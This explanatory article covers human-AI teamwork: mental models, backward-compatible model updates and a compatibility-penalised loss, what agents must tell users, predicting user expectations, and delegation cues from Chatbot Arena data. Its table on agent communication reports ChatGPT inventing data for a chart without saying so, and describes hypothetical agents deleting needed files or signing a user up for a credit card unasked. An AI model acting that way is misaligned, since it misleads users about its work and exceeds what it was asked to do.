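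According to Cabrera and colleagues' summary of earlier studies, explanations of individual answers can make people rely more on an AI whether it is right or wrong, and some teams given explanations did worse than the person or the AI would have done alone. An explanation can make an answer more convincing without helping people predict the AI's next answer. To test whether an explanation improves people's mental models, researchers would have to show people new cases and ask them what the AI will do.

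### Updates that break a correct mental model

Fixing an AI's weaknesses may not be better than describing them. Developers interviewed in earlier research reported fixing one problem and then seeing the system start to fail in unrelated ways. Users then have to relearn where it fails.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it with elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may keep trusting its predictions for them and make worse decisions than she did with the old version.

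To measure the problem, Bansal and colleagues define an update's *compatibility score* as the share of cases the old system got right that the new one also gets right:

$$C(h_1, h_2) = \frac{\text{cases that both } h_1 \text{ and } h_2 \text{ get right}}{\text{cases that } h_1 \text{ gets right}}.$$

Suppose the old system, *h*<sub>1</sub>, is right on 80 of 100 cases. The new one, *h*<sub>2</sub>, is right on 88, but it misses 12 of the 80 that *h*<sub>1</sub> got right, so its compatibility is 68/80, or 0.85. A user who had learned to rely on the AI for exactly those 80 cases, and to handle the other 20 themselves, would go from meeting no errors to meeting 12.

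How much the user loses from an update depends on how serious the errors are. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer from an AI, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for working out the answer themselves. At these rates, the user in the example would have made $3.20 per 100 cases before the update. If they kept the same habits after it, they would make 68 × $0.04 − 12 × $0.16, or $0.80. Someone who learned the new system perfectly would make $3.52. If the user took 100 cases to learn it, they would make $2.40 less over those cases than before the update, and would need another 750 cases to make up the difference.

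In the experiment, players decided whether box-like objects were defective, with help from an AI called Marvin. Marvin's mistakes followed a simple rule, such as being wrong about blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised its accuracy from 80% to 85%. Some players got a compatible update, where the new mistakes were a subset of the old ones, such as small blue squares, while others got an incompatible update that introduced mistakes on new kinds of object. Players did better after the compatible update, but those who got the incompatible one did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin.

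The game made mental models unusually important. The correct labels were random, so nobody could become skilled at the task, and a mistake cost four times what a correct answer earned. An incompatible update would do less harm to a doctor who can often spot a wrong prediction. But players saw the result of every decision immediately, whereas the doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a patient returns.

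### Retraining with a penalty for new errors

Bansal and colleagues then checked whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates. They trained prediction programs on 200 examples and new versions on 5,000. The new versions were more accurate in every case, but their compatibility scores were low.

| Prediction | Logistic regression (a simple statistical model) | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
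| Whether a convict will reoffend | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Whether a borrower will fail to repay | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Whether a patient will die in hospital | 0.40 | 0.76 |

A score of 0.40 means the new version got 60% of the old version's correct cases wrong. Most updates don't involve 25 times as much data, so the problem may usually be smaller than this.

The score can also be misleadingly high when both systems are accurate. In the 100-case example, all 12 of the new system's mistakes are new, yet it scores 0.85. If two systems are each right on 99 of 100 cases, the score can't be below 98/99, even if the new system's one mistake surprises a user who has learned where the old system fails. Developers should therefore also check what share of the new system's mistakes are new.

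To make updates more compatible, Bansal and colleagues change what the new system learns to minimise. An ordinary program minimises a loss *L*, which is large when it gives the correct answer a low probability. They add a penalty that applies only where the old system was right:

$$L_c = L + \lambda_c \cdot \mathbb{1}[h_1(x) = y] \cdot L.$$

The term 𝟙[*h*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) = *y*] is 1 if the old system gave the correct answer *y* in case *x*, and 0 otherwise. The penalty therefore multiplies the loss by 1 + λ<sub>c</sub> in cases the old system got right. If λ<sub>c</sub> is 1, an error in one of these cases counts twice as much as any other error.

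Raising λ<sub>c</sub> made updates more compatible in all three tasks. The first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but pushing compatibility close to its maximum reduced it considerably more. Training the new system to imitate the old one's probabilities gave a worse trade-off, partly because the old system was less accurate.

The penalty protects every case the old system got right, including cases where nobody relied on it. If the doctor never used the AI for children, new errors there wouldn't mislead her, so giving up accuracy to avoid them gains nothing. A developer who knew which cases users relied on could apply the penalty only to those. But when thousands of users rely on the system in different ways, protecting every case the old system got right may be the only practical choice.

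The compatibility score must be adapted for language-model agents, which may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose an agent passes every task 90% of the time, with failures at random. If a developer ran it twice without changing anything, the second run would score about 0.9 for compatibility with the first. A score of 0.9 for a new version would therefore be no evidence that the update had broken anything. The developer should first compare the old version with itself, then see how much lower the new version scores. Many requests also have no single right answer, so someone has to decide what counts as success.

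### What an agent has to tell its user

People who use a language-model agent have to keep track of what it does as well as whether its answers are right. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists what such an agent must convey at each stage of a task.

| Stage | What the user needs to know | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before | What the agent can do | A user asks for a chart of a public dataset and gets one based on made-up data |
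| Before | What it is about to do | It deletes old files that the user still needs |
| During | What it is doing now | It orders supplies that won't ship until next month |
| After | What else it changed | It books a flight and also signs the user up for a credit card |
| After | Whether it achieved the goal | Its literature review leaves out important papers |

The chart is a real example from ChatGPT. ChatGPT could browse the web, but the tool it used to run code had no internet access, so it invented the data. A user who knew that ChatGPT could browse would reasonably have expected it to fetch the dataset. To predict what it would do, they also needed to know when it could browse. Documentation rarely gives this kind of detail in a usable form. The document describing GPT-4's abilities and risks, for example, is more than 60 pages long.

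An agent can also convey too much. Bansal and colleagues describe a user who receives dozens of updates a day from an agent that manages their social media. The user overlooks an update about a post that the agent has moved to the date of a sensitive event. Asking permission for everything has the same drawback, since people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them. Bansal and colleagues suggest asking before actions that are costly, irreversible or likely to go against the user's preferences. An agent with a good model of its user could go further and mention only the steps the user wouldn't expect.

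An agent is harder to predict when it seems inconsistent. It may fetch real data for a chart one day and generate the data from memory the next, or prove a theorem twice but check only one of the proofs. Sometimes the agent only seems inconsistent because the user's mental model is incomplete. A shopping agent that buys the more expensive of two parts may know that the cheaper one won't fit, and it can explain this to the user, as the robot did with the boxes. If the agent really does vary at random, explaining one choice won't help the user predict the next, and the developer would do better to make the behaviour consistent.

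The list also covers updates. An agent's abilities change over time, so telling users about them once is not enough. After an update, the most useful message for an experienced user would list tasks that the old version handled well but the new one doesn't. A compatibility test would identify some of these tasks.

### Anticipating what users want

An agent has to identify what its user expects before it can decide what needs explaining. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, tested how well language models can work out what people want from an answer. They started with 4.8 million real chatbot conversations and selected 12,000 in which the user's later messages revealed something they had wanted from the first answer. For example, someone who replies "make it shorter" evidently wanted a short answer. The selected conversations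 contained an average of 2.91 such expectations.

The researchers then gave six models only the user's first message and asked them to predict these expectations. *Coverage* is the share of a user's expectations that match at least one prediction, averaged over conversations. Even with ten guesses, the best model reached only about 40% coverage. The models were better at predicting expectations about organisation and presentation than those about practical usefulness or following specific instructions.

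This figure probably understates how well models anticipate users. The expectations come from follow-up messages, so most are ones the original chatbot had failed to meet. A user who wanted a polite email in English and got one had no reason to mention it. Some follow-ups may also express new wishes that no model could predict from the first message, since people often discover what they want by seeing a draft. The six models were GPT-4o, from 2024, and five small open models, so current systems may do better.

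Li and colleagues also trained a small add-on that gives a model a summary of what the user probably expects before it answers. This raised one model's average score for meeting users' expectations from 2.17 to 2.37 on a 1-to-5 scale, and another's from 2.39 to 2.50. These gains are small, and GPT-4o did the scoring, although its scores agreed well with human judges' scores on a sample. When a wrong guess would cause serious problems, an agent may do better to ask the user or show them a plan.

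### Choosing an agent for a task

People choosing between several agents have to guess which will do best at a task. They usually generalise from the few answers they have seen, which can mislead them. Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, proposes showing people how each agent has performed on similar requests.

The data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question and pick the better one or declare a tie. Gu sorts the questions into 30 types by meaning and calculates two numbers for each type. A model's *win rate* is the share of its comparisons that it won, and the *tie rate* is the share of all comparisons that ended in a tie. When a new request arrives, the system would:

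1. Show the user what type of task it thinks this is, and let them correct it.
2. Choose the model with the highest win rate for that type.
3. If the tie rate is above a set level, take extra care, for example by asking a clarifying question or having a second model check the work.
4. Tell the user why it chose that model, and keep a record in case something goes wrong.

Knowing the type of question improved predictions of which model people would prefer, so the types carry some useful information. But the proposal is untested with users, and both numbers could mislead them. A win rate compares a model with its rivals, so a model can have the highest win rate on legal questions and still get most of them wrong. Ties also lower the win rate, so a model that never loses but ties in 60% of its comparisons has a win rate of 40%.

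The tie rate is a questionable sign of risk, because people may declare a tie when both answers are bad or both are good. If two models correctly name the capital of France, most people will call it a tie, and the system might then ask a second model to check an answer that nobody doubts. Gu treats the tie rate as a sign of disagreement rather than a measure of difficulty, but that reading also fails when everyone agrees the two answers are equally good.

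Behaviour descriptions avoid these problems by stating how often an AI is right, though someone first has to check its answers. Researchers could give some people each agent's accuracy by type of task, give others the win rates, and give the rest nothing. They could then update one agent partway through without changing the cues, to see how long people keep following outdated advice.
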